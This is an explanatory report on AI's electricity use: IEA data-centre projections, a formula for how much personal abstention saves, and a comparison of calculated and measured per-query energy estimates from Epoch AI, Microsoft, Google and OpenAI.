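# Does cutting back on personal AI use reduce AI's total energy demand?

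## What drives AI's electricity use, and where a user's choice enters

Artificial intelligence (AI) services such as chatbots run in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need electricity for computing and cooling. Data centres' electricity demand is growing several times faster than the world's total, and AI is a major reason. Some people have cut back on AI or given it up for the sake of the climate, while others call this pointless.

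Balaam (2025), in *Why I Don't Use AI*, lists four reasons for avoiding language models, the programs behind chatbots, and puts their "devastating environmental impact" first. Balaam argues that data centres' total energy use rose only a little between 2010 and 2020 but has climbed steeply since because of AI. Masley, in *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, focuses on individual use, firmly rejects boycotting or rationing ChatGPT, and calls efforts to discourage chatbot use "a pointless distraction for the climate movement". Hannah Ritchie, head of research at the statistics website Our World in Data, reached much the same view in May 2025, having "stopped worrying about it" after looking at the data on individual use (quoted in Willison 2025, *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*). A milder position is to keep using AI but cut wasteful use. Knowable Magazine's *Four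 ways to reduce energy use with AI chatbots* (2026) reports researchers' suggestions to switch off AI summaries in web search when looking for a particular article, and to choose small specialised models for jobs such as translation.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because AI's total electricity use can be large and rising while any one person's share is tiny. Neither number is enough to determine whether the total falls when a person abstains, or by how much. That depends partly on where the electricity goes.

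### What the electricity is for

Developers first have to produce a model through computation called training. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, puts a recent leading model's training at around 100 septillion calculations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. Training the final version of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Development as a whole takes even more energy, because companies use many times more computing on experiments, abandoned approaches and models they never release.

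Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time someone uses it. A query is one prompt and the model's answer to it. The model processes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and produces its answer one token at a time, so a longer answer takes more computation. Ostrovsky puts a chatbot reply at roughly 100 trillion calculations. At that rate, a leading model's final training run takes as many calculations as a trillion replies, or a little over a year of ChatGPT's traffic at its mid-2025 level of 2.5 billion prompts a day.

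Two newer kinds of AI, reasoning models and agents, use much more energy for inference. A reasoning model writes out long hidden reasoning before it answers, and each hidden token uses energy just as a visible one does. An agent works through a task in many steps, calling a model repeatedly, as coding assistants do when they write and test software on their own. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), notes that agents can keep running while no one waits for a reply, so the hours someone spends at a keyboard no longer limit how much AI they use. According to the report, inference also uses clearly more energy than training.

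That shift towards inference matters for anyone thinking of cutting back, because skipping a query directly avoids some inference. Training the model has already used its electricity, and a user can affect future training only indirectly, by slightly reducing the incentive to build the next model.

Electricity use is measured in watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour, or a 10-watt light bulb in six minutes. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion watt-hours. Ostrovsky puts an average American household's use at about 29,000 Wh a day, so one terawatt-hour would supply about 95,000 such households for a year. Gigawatts measure the rate at which a building or a country uses electricity at a given moment. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh.

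In an AI data centre the chips take less than half the power, according to Ostrovsky, and cooling accounts for a good part of the rest. Engineers measure the building's overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the data centre's total electricity divided by what its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, each watt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 watt-hours for cooling, power distribution and other overhead. The IEA gives 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large sites and 1.5 to 1.7 for older ones. Moving from 1.6 to 1.2 cuts total consumption by a quarter for the same computing. Builders largely determine a site's PUE when they choose its location and cooling system, and users have no control over it. Published energy figures also differ widely because they have different system boundaries, meaning they count different things. A figure that covers only chips will be far lower than one that includes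 whole servers, idle machines and cooling.

Operators can also reduce the energy used for inference. The most important method for a single user is batching, which means processing many people's queries at once on the same chips so that the energy is spread among them.

### How large the total is, and how fast it grows

Data centres worldwide used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world total. That was 17% more than the year before, while global electricity demand grew by 3%, according to the IEA announcement *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Consumption in AI-focused data centres, which have large numbers of servers built around specialised AI chips, rose by 50%. In the IEA's central projection, the Base Case, the data centre total reaches about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity, and AI-focused data centres account for about 465 TWh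 of it.

| | 2025 (TWh) | 2030, Base Case (TWh) |
|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 | about 950 |
| AI-focused data centres | roughly 150 (implied) | about 465 |
| Other data centres | roughly 335 (implied) | about 485 |

The implied figures follow from the IEA's statement that AI-focused consumption slightly more than triples by 2030. By these figures, AI-focused data centres use under a third of data centre electricity today and account for about two thirds of the growth. They only approximate AI's own use, since some AI runs in ordinary data centres and AI-focused ones also do other work.

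According to the IEA, AI's energy demand depends on efficiency gains, rising uptake, and new capabilities that allow more energy-intensive uses. Energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, while the big model providers reported three times as many active users over the past year. If each user had kept making the same requests, these two changes would have cut the electricity used to answer them by about 70%. Instead, electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The comparison is rough because the periods do not match exactly and the data-centre total includes training, but the gap is too large for growth in users to explain. Heavier use per person, more energy-intensive tasks, business customers and training must account for it.

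The IEA bases its projection on how many servers the industry ships, how much power they draw, and how many more manufacturers expect to ship, rather than on the number of queries. In its Base Case, annual shipments of AI chips rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030. Users' decisions affect such a projection only if they change how many servers companies order and switch on. Two of the IEA's alternative cases overlap with what a restrained user does. In the Headwinds Case, people and firms take up AI more slowly, and in the High Efficiency Case, demand stays the same but providers match models to tasks more closely. Both cases also include other changes. The Headwinds Case, for example, includes weaker investment and delays in getting power, so the difference between it and the Base Case is not an estimate of what personal abstention would do.

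The IEA's newer *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). This projection is from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which covers policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history'*). Rounding could explain much of the difference from the earlier report's 950 TWh, and in both projections the total about doubles.

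Other forecasters go much higher. Ostrovsky puts AI computing's worldwide power draw at tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, which fits reasonably well with the IEA's figures (150 TWh over 2025 averages 17 gigawatts, and the total was growing fast). Extending current trends to the end of the decade would put AI data centres in the United States alone at 100 gigawatts. Running constantly, they would use 876 TWh a year, nearly double what the IEA expects from AI-focused sites worldwide. The IEA's projection is lower because it reflects physical limits. For example, the supply of high-end memory chips limits new AI servers to about 25 gigawatts a year through 2027, and grid connections can take five to ten years in many places. These limits make the IEA's projection for 2030 more believable. They loosen after 2030, and the IEA says consumption could then exceed its current projection.

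### Electricity, emissions and local strain

People who worry about AI's energy use may be concerned about its total electricity consumption, the carbon dioxide released in generating that electricity, or the strain on the grid and neighbourhood around a particular data centre. A measure can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged.

Carbon emissions depend on the source of the power as much as on the amount. In *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, Kitson (2026) reports from the November *Outlook* that by 2030 natural gas will supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal will supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, and renewables will meet around 70% of data centres' needs in the European Union. A terawatt-hour used in Virginia therefore has a quite different effect on the climate from one used in Spain.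 Because emissions rise by 70% while electricity use doubles, the average unit of power gets cleaner, by about 15% if both figures start from the same year. A company that moves its computing to a cleaner grid lowers emissions without using less electricity.

Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity but as much as 20 to 30% in the regions where they cluster, so they can strain local grids far more than their global share suggests. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked for 16 gigawatts of grid connections, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator responded with a temporary cap of 1.2 gigawatts. Relieving this strain may require only a small cut in annual consumption. Ostrovsky reports an estimate that if American data centres partly shut down at peak times, giving up only 0.25% of their annual consumption, the grid would have 76 gigawatts of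 spare capacity, though doing so poses serious technical problems. Local pollution is a separate problem, which cleaner power elsewhere does not solve. Nitrogen dioxide levels spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed gas turbines to power a data centre there.

People who stop using a chatbot usually don't know which data centre would have handled their requests, so they can't target the savings at a high-emission or strained grid. They can most plausibly hope to reduce total electricity use, which is what this report examines.

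### Where a user's choice enters

The fall in total electricity use that comes from personal restraint is a product of four factors:

**people who cut back × uses each avoids × energy per use × pass-through**

Pass-through is the fall in total AI use as a share of the use one person avoids, after others have responded, for instance by using the computing capacity that person freed. It is one if total use falls by the full amount avoided and zero if total use does not fall.

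Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a million people each give up ten queries a day, a query takes 1 Wh, and pass-through is one half. In a year they would avoid 3.65 billion queries, which would have used 3.65 billion Wh. Half of that would remain as a saving, about 0.0018 TWh, or four millionths of the electricity data centres used in 2025. Ten times as many people, or ten times the energy per query, would make the saving ten times larger. If pass-through were zero, there would be no saving.

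The energy saved by switching to a lighter model instead of abstaining is likewise the number of uses switched multiplied by the difference in energy per use between the two models. Providers also affect this choice. The IEA observes that competition and user expectations push companies to deploy more capable models than a task needs, so users may not have a lighter option or may not know that one exists.

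The factors also depend on one another. More than 90% of Americans who use AI use free chatbots, Ostrovsky notes, and these need little computing for each reply. Multiplying the number of people who give up casual chatbot questions by an average that includes coding agents would therefore overstate the energy saved. If they were willing to cut back, a few heavy users of agents could save more than many occasional chatbot users.

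Each factor in the product has its own kind of evidence. Surveys and experiments indicate how many people cut back and what prompts them to. Records of actual use, where researchers can get them, show how many uses each person avoids. Estimates of energy per use come from engineering calculations, laboratory measurements and figures companies publish about their own systems. Pass-through is not measured directly, so any estimate of it has to rest on economic theory and on how demand changed after earlier efficiency gains and price cuts.

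## Calculated estimates of the energy in one query

Until 2025 the companies that run chatbots published almost nothing about how much energy a query uses, so outsiders calculated it. They multiplied the power a server draws by the amount of server time one answer takes. Manufacturers publish the power ratings of their servers, but the time is much harder to find out. It depends on the size of the model, the length of the answer and the number of people sharing the chips, and companies keep most of that secret. The estimates ranged from about 0.3 Wh to about 3 Wh, mainly because of different assumptions about time.

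### Where 3 Wh came from

The claim that a ChatGPT query uses about 3 Wh, ten times as much as a Google search, goes back to *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a commentary in the energy journal *Joule*. De Vries used an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI needed 3,617 servers in early 2023 to answer 195 million requests a day. Each server held eight of Nvidia's A100 chips and had a power rating of 6.5 kilowatts. If all the servers drew full power day and night, they would use 564 million Wh a day, or 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries gave this as a maximum.

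Two other numbers seemed to confirm it, but both had problems. The chairman of Google's parent company had said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search, and Google had said in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh. Together these imply 3 Wh only if energy use rises in proportion to cost, and the search figure was 14 years old. The other number came from BLOOM, an open research model that had used 3.96 Wh per request. As Epoch AI pointed out in its 2025 article *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, BLOOM's machines were handling only 558 requests an hour, without batching, so each request accounted for far more of the machines' energy than it would in a busy commercial service.

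SemiAnalysis also calculated how many servers a service like ChatGPT would need, rather than counting OpenAI's. Epoch AI found that the calculation assumed prompts of 4,000 tokens and answers of 2,000 tokens (about 1,500 words). Dividing the servers' energy by the number of requests therefore gives the energy of an exchange much longer than most people's chats.

### Why a later calculation came out ten times lower

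Epoch AI based its estimate on the number of calculations a model performs. A model's parameters are the numbers set during training, and producing one token takes about two calculations for each parameter in use. OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4o, then its main general-purpose model, so the group made a deliberately high guess of 400 billion parameters, with a quarter of them active at any moment. That gives 200 billion calculations per token, and 100 trillion for an answer of 500 tokens.

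Nvidia's H100 chip, the successor to the A100, can perform 989 trillion calculations a second, so at full speed it would finish such an answer in a tenth of a second. Epoch AI assumed that chips running language models reach only 10% of full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. It supported this assumption with market prices. Renting enough chips to produce a million tokens with Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B would cost about 22 cents if they ran at full speed, but companies charged about $3.50 for a million tokens. If competition kept profits low, the chips must have been running at roughly a tenth of full speed or less.

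An answer then takes one second of one chip's time. An H100 can draw up to 1,500 watts, including its share of the power used by the server and the building. The group assumed an average of 70% of that, or 1,050 watts, which comes to 0.29 Wh over one second.

In the same terms, the older estimate works out at about 13 chip-seconds per request on SemiAnalysis's servers, with each chip accounting for about 810 watts. The lower estimate has a higher power per chip, so the whole difference comes from its using fewer chip-seconds. Its shorter answer explains a factor of four, and its smaller number of active parameters explains a factor of 1.75. Its faster chip and shorter prompt can account for the rest.

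Epoch AI thought 0.3 Wh was probably too high for many queries, because the average answer in one large collection of chatbot conversations was about half as long as it had assumed. It also found that other plausible assumptions could lower the estimate to 0.1 Wh or raise it to between 1 and 4 Wh.

### Calculating from tokens per second

Researchers who know how fast a model writes don't have to guess how many calculations it needs. In *How Hungry is AI?*, Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025) estimated the energy use of 30 models, many of them closed, from speeds that anyone can observe by paying for access. They added the delay before the first token appears to the time the service needs to write the rest, then multiplied the total by each query's share of the server's power. They estimated that GPT-4o uses 0.42 Wh to answer a 100-token prompt with 300 tokens.

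The estimate's weak point is the number of users who share a server at one time, which nobody outside the company knows. Jegham and colleagues assumed eight. In their test, going from four users to eight cut the energy per query by about 45%, and going from eight to sixteen cut it by another 43%. GPT-4o's figure would therefore be about 0.77 Wh with four users and 0.24 Wh with sixteen.

Assuming a fixed number of users also makes a slow service look wasteful, although it may be slow because more people are sharing its chips, which lowers the energy per user. Some of the results look odd for this reason. Llama 3.1 70B is estimated to use 1.27 Wh for a short query, while Llama 3.3 70B, a model of the same size, uses 0.24 Wh. The estimate for GPT-4o mini, 0.58 Wh, is higher than the one for GPT-4o, even though OpenAI charged less than a tenth as much for GPT-4o mini. Jegham and colleagues concluded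 that GPT-4o mini ran on older chips because it was slow, which may be right, but heavier sharing would also slow it down.

A team at Microsoft avoided this problem by using the speed of the whole server, counting the tokens it writes for all its users together. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, calculate the energy of a query in watt-hours as:

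**PUE × server power (kilowatts) × output tokens ÷ tokens per second ÷ 3.6**

Dividing an answer's output tokens by the server's tokens per second gives the seconds of server time the answer uses. Multiplying by the server's power in kilowatts gives the energy in kilojoules, and multiplying by PUE adds the building's overhead. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. The formula needs no separate term for batching, because the tokens per second are the server's total across all the queries it handles at once.

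Suppose a server draws 7.1 kilowatts and generates 2,000 tokens a second in a building with a PUE of 1.2. A 300-token answer takes 0.15 seconds of server time and uses about 0.36 Wh, while a 5,000-token answer takes 2.5 seconds and uses about 6 Wh.

Oviedo and colleagues used ranges instead of single values for most of the inputs:

- **Server power:** centred on 70% of the 10.2-kilowatt maximum for a server with eight H100 chips, and mostly between 40% and 90%.
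- **PUE:** mostly between 1.05 and 1.40.
- **Answer length:** a median of 300 tokens, with half of all answers between 129 and 618. Prompts had a fixed length of 500 tokens.
- **Tokens per second:** estimated from published benchmarks of five open models on fully loaded servers.

They then drew 10,000 random combinations and calculated the energy for each. Three of the five models have more than 200 billion parameters, and the team used these as stand-ins for leading commercial models. For these, the median was 0.31 Wh, and the middle half of results ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. The version that Oviedo and colleagues published in *Joule* in 2026 gives the same median. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* quotes 0.34 Wh from an earlier version. Google and OpenAI have given similar figures for their own services, which are covered in the next section.

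Dividing each estimate by the length of its answer shows how much they agree:

| Estimate | Answer length (tokens) | Wh per query | Wh per 1,000 tokens of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries, using SemiAnalysis | 2,000 | 2.9 (maximum) | 1.5 |
| Epoch AI | 500 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jegham and colleagues, GPT-4o | 300 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary answers | 300 (median) | 0.31 (median) | about 1.0 |
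| Oviedo and colleagues, long answers | 5,000 (median) | 3.91 (median) | about 0.8 |

Estimates of the energy per query differ by a factor of ten or more, but estimates per token differ by a factor of only about two and a half. The comparison is rough, because processing prompts also uses energy and SemiAnalysis assumed long prompts. Still, it suggests that the dispute over whether a query uses 0.3 or 3 Wh is largely about what counts as a typical query.

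### The claim that older figures are 4 to 20 times too high

Oviedo and colleagues argue that widely quoted estimates overstate the energy of a query by 4 to 20 times because they do not reflect how commercial services run. They base this range on comparisons of estimates for the same models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AI Energy Score, a laboratory benchmark, gives about 1.0 Wh after an adjustment for number format, while they estimate 0.09 Wh. In 2025 the IEA estimated about 1.25 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B, compared with their 0.06 Wh, and about 2.25 Wh for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with their 0.63 Wh.

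The explanation is convincing for the three higher figures, because none of them allowed for batching. It fits de Vries's estimate less well, although the team lists that estimate among those that ignored production conditions. Most of the difference there comes from the 2,000-token answer, which the illustrative server above would use about 2.4 Wh to write. Someone who often asks for long reports may use about 3 Wh per query even on a well-run service.

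The claim also covers only queries to large, busy services. A model that a company or a hobbyist runs on a lightly used machine may well use as much energy per answer as in the laboratory figures.

### How answer length and model size change the result

When Oviedo and colleagues raised the median answer length from 300 tokens to 5,000, as a reasoning model or a long task might require, the median energy per query rose from 0.31 to 3.91 Wh, with half the results between 2.15 and 7.05 Wh. Energy rose 13-fold while length rose almost 17-fold because, in their benchmarks, servers generated tokens somewhat faster for longer answers, up to a point. The estimate for DeepSeek-R1 was 10.6 Wh.

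These figures are probably too low for very long answers. The benchmarks stop at about 4,000 tokens, and the team assumed that speed stays constant beyond that, although real servers slow down. Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues (2026), in *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference*, explain why. For each new token, the chips have to read back stored data about all the earlier ones, so each token takes a little more energy than the one before. Their formula, which follows from the structure of the models, predicted the chips' energy use across 13 open models with an average error of about 12%. They also found that when a model reasoned for longer, its accuracy improved but its energy use rose faster than its accuracy. Accuracy per unit of energy was highest at a middle setting and fell to as little as a third of that at the extremes.

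A user who can choose the reasoning setting can therefore substantially change how much energy each query uses. For OpenAI's GPT-5, Jegham and colleagues estimated 2.33 Wh for a medium-length query with minimal reasoning and 17.15 Wh with high reasoning. But GPT-5 can switch automatically between a fast version and a reasoning version, so some users will not know which one answered them.

The energy in a query also depends on the size of the model. For ordinary answers, Oviedo and colleagues' estimates range from 0.06 Wh for Mixtral 8x22B and 0.09 Wh for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.39 Wh for Llama 3.1 405B. Mixtral has more parameters in total than the 70B model but activates only some of them for each token. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) offers a simpler rule in which energy per output token rises in proportion to the number of parameters, from 0.22 joules for a 70-billion-parameter model to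 0.37 joules for one with 120 billion. By these estimates, a model a few times smaller saves most of the energy in an answer of the same length. The saving shrinks if the smaller model needs several attempts or has to reason for longer.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes a server that is always full, but real demand rises and falls during the day, and companies keep spare machines ready. Oviedo and colleagues add 31% for this unused capacity and for networking equipment, but only when they calculate totals. With the 31% added, their median query would use about 0.41 Wh.

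In the same paper's supplement, a server draws 11.3 kilowatts at full load and 2.7 kilowatts when idle, so about a quarter of its full-load power doesn't depend on how many queries arrive. Skipping a query therefore saves somewhat less energy than the average these calculations give, unless the company switches servers off or buys fewer of them.

The speeds are uncertain too. In two benchmarks in the supplement, the same type of server runs Llama 3.1 405B with 500-token prompts and 2,000-token answers. The speed is 2,050 tokens a second in one and 3,662 in the other, so the choice between them changes the estimated energy by a factor of 1.8. Servers in such tests run at full load with no users waiting for answers, so a commercial service may be slower.

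A larger omission from the main calculation is the energy for reading the prompt, which makes little difference for a typed question but a lot for an uploaded document. On the faster of the two benchmarks, the speed falls to 579 tokens a second with a 5,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, so each token of the answer takes more than six times as much energy. Epoch AI estimated about 2.5 Wh for a question about a 10,000-token article and almost 40 Wh for 100,000 tokens, or roughly 200 pages. It noted that companies had probably found more efficient ways of handling very long prompts, and that a prompt has to be read only once per conversation.

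For closed models, all these calculations rely on guesses about the models' size. Epoch AI thought its estimate of GPT-4o's size could be off by a factor of two. Jegham and colleagues put the main OpenAI and Anthropic models in their largest size class, and Oviedo and colleagues used open models as stand-ins.

Everyone who wrote the *Joule* paper works for Microsoft, which sells AI services and has an interest in low figures. That is a reason to check the work, which other researchers can do because it uses open models and published benchmarks. The result also agrees with Epoch AI's estimate, which used a different method. The choice of what counts as a typical query is harder to check, and it affects the headline figure more than any other assumption.

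### Estimates for the models of 2026

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, estimate a median of 0.30 Wh per query, almost the same as the Microsoft result. They simulated six kinds of task on four recent open models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3. Their predictions of server speed were within a factor of two on 12 of 13 public benchmarks that they had not used to build the simulation. The agreement with Microsoft is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because they took their assumptions about server power, PUE and spare capacity from the Microsoft paper.

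Their mean is 0.80 Wh, 2.7 times the median, because the most energy-intensive 10% of requests use 58% of the total energy.

| Task | Median (Wh) | Mean (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| General chat | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Long document | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| Code completion | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Answer based on retrieved documents | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning | 0.85 | 1.60 |
| Deep problem solving | 2.42 | 5.46 |

Estimating how much energy a group of people would save by cutting back requires the mean, because the total is the number of queries multiplied by the mean energy per query. The median describes an ordinary query and leaves out the effect of the rare ones that use far more energy. The Microsoft simulation has the same skew. Its total for a billion queries a day works out to 0.73 Wh each, including the 31% addition, which is more than twice the usually quoted median. Garland and Heneghan chose their mix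 of tasks for illustration, so their overall mean of 0.80 Wh is less reliable than their figures for each task. Giving up a casual chat saves about 0.26 Wh, while giving up a deep problem-solving request saves about 20 times as much.

Ostrovsky's 2026 guide for Epoch AI gives a higher figure for casual use, about 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply to a 100-word message. This figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, which skipping the message does not save.

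### Agents and the limits of counting queries

Agents are the hardest case for this method, because each call they make to a model includes a long prompt containing the instructions, files and results so far. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues report that agents have raised the median prompt length from around 1,000 tokens to 68,000. They calculate that a call from an agent uses 13 times as much energy as an ordinary one, or 4.8 times as much if the server stores the parts of the prompt it has already processed. These figures are for a single call, and a task may need many.

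Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* estimates the energy used by one heavy user, its author, who sent 1,138 prompts to AI agents over eight weeks. The agents processed 3.2 billion tokens. At the usual rate for a chat query, the prompts would have used about 0.3 kilowatt-hours. Calculations based on tokens gave 70 to 330 kilowatt-hours, depending on the method and the energy assumed for rereading stored text. That is roughly 60 to 290 watt-hours per prompt, as much as several hundred ordinary chat answers.

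Mytton concludes in *Energy use of AI inference* that energy per query is becoming a poor measure and that researchers should measure energy per completed task. Tasks are harder to count than queries, but when people use agents, it is very hard to tell from the number of prompts how much energy they use or could save.

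## Measured energy in laboratories and in companies' data centres

Calculated estimates rely on assumptions about a server's speed, its power draw and how many people share it. Measurements on real machines replace some of those assumptions. University researchers measure open models on hardware they control, which lets them change one setting at a time but doesn't show them how a commercial service runs. Companies can measure their own services under real traffic, but they decide what to count and publish, and outsiders can't repeat the work.

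### Reading the power of a running chip

AI chips have built-in power sensors, which Nvidia's software reads at short intervals while a model runs. Researchers multiply each reading by the time until the next one and add up the results to get the energy in joules. A chip that draws 600 watts for six seconds uses 3,600 joules, or 1 Wh. They then divide the total by the number of answers or tokens the chip produced in that time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, sampled chips this way and found that total energy rises linearly with the length of the answer, as the simpler calculations assume.

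Sensors on AI chips don't measure the power used by the rest of the server. In *TokenPowerBench*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also read the sensors for the ordinary processors and memory, and measured the whole server's power through its management system or a metered power unit in the rack. They labelled each reading according to whether the model was processing the prompt or writing the answer. The AI chips typically accounted for over 60% of the energy, and the fans for a few percent. For Llama 3 70B, lengthening the prompt from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens roughly tripled the energy per token.

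The ML.ENERGY project offers open-source software for measuring AI's energy use and an online leaderboard for AI users and developers (University of Michigan, *AI energy use*, 2026). The leaderboard's third version adds reasoning tasks and Nvidia's newer B200 chips (ML.ENERGY, *Release*, 2026). The project's January 2026 paper, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues), covers 46 models and seven tasks in 1,858 configurations.

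Chung and colleagues start measuring once the server is handling as many queries at once as it can. They then divide the chips' energy use by the number of tokens produced in the same period. This excludes the beginning and end of a test, when the server is handling fewer queries and would use more energy per token. It also counts only the chips, which account for 50 to 70% of a data centre's power. Many of their comparisons use each model's lowest-energy configuration, so those results are closer to the best a service could achieve than to what a typical one does.

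### Why batch size changes the result

A chip draws static power whenever it is on, plus additional power that depends on how much work it does. If a job keeps only 60% of the chip's computing units busy, the chip still draws all its static power until the job ends. Adding queries to the batch uses the spare units and spreads the static energy over more tokens. Chung and colleagues found that larger batches can cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Niu and colleagues tested batches of 32 to 1,024 queries and found that energy per token varied by a factor of two to three, with the steepest drop at batch sizes below 256.

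Larger batches make users wait longer for each token, so a company can't always choose the most efficient size. Memory also limits batch size, because the chips have to store data about every token in every conversation. In Chung and colleagues' tests, one B200 chip running Qwen 3 32B could handle 512 ordinary chats at once but only 128 long reasoning problems, which used about twice as much energy per token.

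Batching also affects how much energy a skipped query saves. If a larger batch would still cut energy per token sharply, skipping a query saves much less than the average energy per query. DeepSeek-R1's energy per token was still falling sharply at the largest batch that fitted in the memory of eight B200 chips. For a smaller coding model, energy per token had almost stopped falling at a batch of about 512, so the average is a better guide to the saving.

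The AI Energy Score, a benchmark led by researchers at the AI company Hugging Face and the software company Salesforce, processes queries one at a time (a batch size of one). Its researchers give each model the same 1,000 queries ten times on H100 chips, average the results, and award one to five stars based on chip energy alone. These identical conditions make it easier for buyers to compare models' energy use. But Chung and colleagues argue that processing one query at a time leaves the chips so underused that the results don't represent a real service.

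### One model, measured at 0.04 Wh and at 1 Wh

Oviedo and colleagues compared two energy measurements of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The median answer used about 0.04 Wh in the ML.ENERGY benchmark, which was run with batching. The average answer used about 1.01 Wh, or 25 times as much, in the AI Energy Score, which was run without batching.

Both figures are meant to describe a model that stores its numbers in 8 bits, but both tests used 16 bits, which takes more computing. The team divided the AI Energy Score's original 1.72 Wh by 1.7, the average speed gain that Nvidia reports for 8-bit numbers. It left ML.ENERGY's figure unchanged, assuming that four chips running the 16-bit model were equivalent to eight running the 8-bit one. Without the adjustment, the two figures differ by a factor of 43. Dividing by 1.7 is doubtful for an unbatched test, because Chung and colleagues found that 8-bit numbers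 reliably saved energy only in large batches. In batches of 8 to 16, 8-bit numbers raised energy use by a median of 30%.

Batching probably explains most of the gap. Niu and colleagues' smallest batch was already 32, so the two- to threefold spread they measured leaves out the smaller batches, where batching helps most. Jegham and colleagues found that at small sizes, each doubling of users nearly halves the energy per query. Software probably contributes too. The AI Energy Score uses a general-purpose library called Transformers, and Niu and colleagues found that two specialised serving programs used 25 to 40% less energy per token.

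Laboratory results can also differ widely because of aspects of the test setup other than a batch size of one. Niu and colleagues reported roughly 40 to 60 joules per token for Llama 3.1 405B on 16 H100 chips. ML.ENERGY measured 0.21 Wh for an answer averaging 367 tokens from the same model, or about 2 joules per token. In Niu and colleagues' largest test, the 16 chips produced only about 50 to 60 tokens a second, while eight chips produced thousands in the industry benchmarks used for the calculated estimates.

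### What Google counted

In August 2025, Google published the first detailed energy measurement of a large commercial AI service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh in May 2025.

The researchers identified every model involved in answering prompts, including small supporting models that route prompts and rank answers. They then measured the power drawn by the machines assigned to those models, recorded how long each machine was working or idle, and added the building's energy overhead. They divided the total energy by the number of prompts over a day or longer. Because they measured machines serving real traffic, they did not have to guess how many prompts were processed together.

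| What Google counted | Wh per median prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same servers | 0.06 |
| Idle machines kept ready for traffic peaks and failures | 0.02 |
| Cooling, power conversion and other building overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The figure leaves out training, data storage, the internet connection and the user's own phone or computer. It also leaves out the network inside the data centre, whose energy use the team considered negligible for a text prompt. The total for everything included is about 1.7 times the energy of the chips alone, so laboratory figures that cover only the chips can be roughly scaled up by that factor.

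The team also calculated a narrower figure of 0.10 Wh, to show what earlier methods would have given. It counts only the energy used by the chips, and only in the 10% of data centres that used the least energy per prompt, to match benchmarks, which usually run on fully loaded machines. Google could have published this figure, 2.4 times lower for the same service, without measuring anything incorrectly.

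The published "median" is unusual because it is one model's average energy per prompt. The researchers calculated this average for each model, ranked the models rather than individual prompts, and found the model that served the middle prompt. The figure therefore mixes short and long prompts to that model and leaves out all prompts to models that use more energy.

### The 33-fold fall in a year

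Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to fuller use of the machines. The fall implies a median of about 8 Wh in May 2024, nearly three times the maximum that de Vries calculated for ChatGPT in 2023. Google apparently started from a very high level, so the same rate of improvement would be hard to repeat.

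Using the median could also exaggerate the fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 55% of prompts go to a large model using 2 Wh each and 45% to a small one using 0.2 Wh. The median is 2 Wh. If a tenth of all prompts move from the large model to the small one, the median drops tenfold to 0.2 Wh, while the mean drops only from 1.19 to 1.01 Wh. Google hasn't published enough to show whether a shift like this happened. The paper lists smaller models such as Gemini Flash among the sources of the improvement but gives no mean, so outsiders can't tell how much the mean energy per prompt fell.

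### OpenAI's figure and other disclosures

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh, but he gave no method or system boundary. Oviedo and colleagues note that it's unclear whether OpenAI measured or estimated the number, and that Altman didn't specify the query length, hardware or mix of models. If the figure covers only the chips, applying Google's ratio of total to chip energy raises it to almost 0.6 Wh. Altman's figure is close to independent calculations for GPT-4o, so it is plausible for an ordinary chat in mid-2025, but without a method it can't serve as separate evidence.

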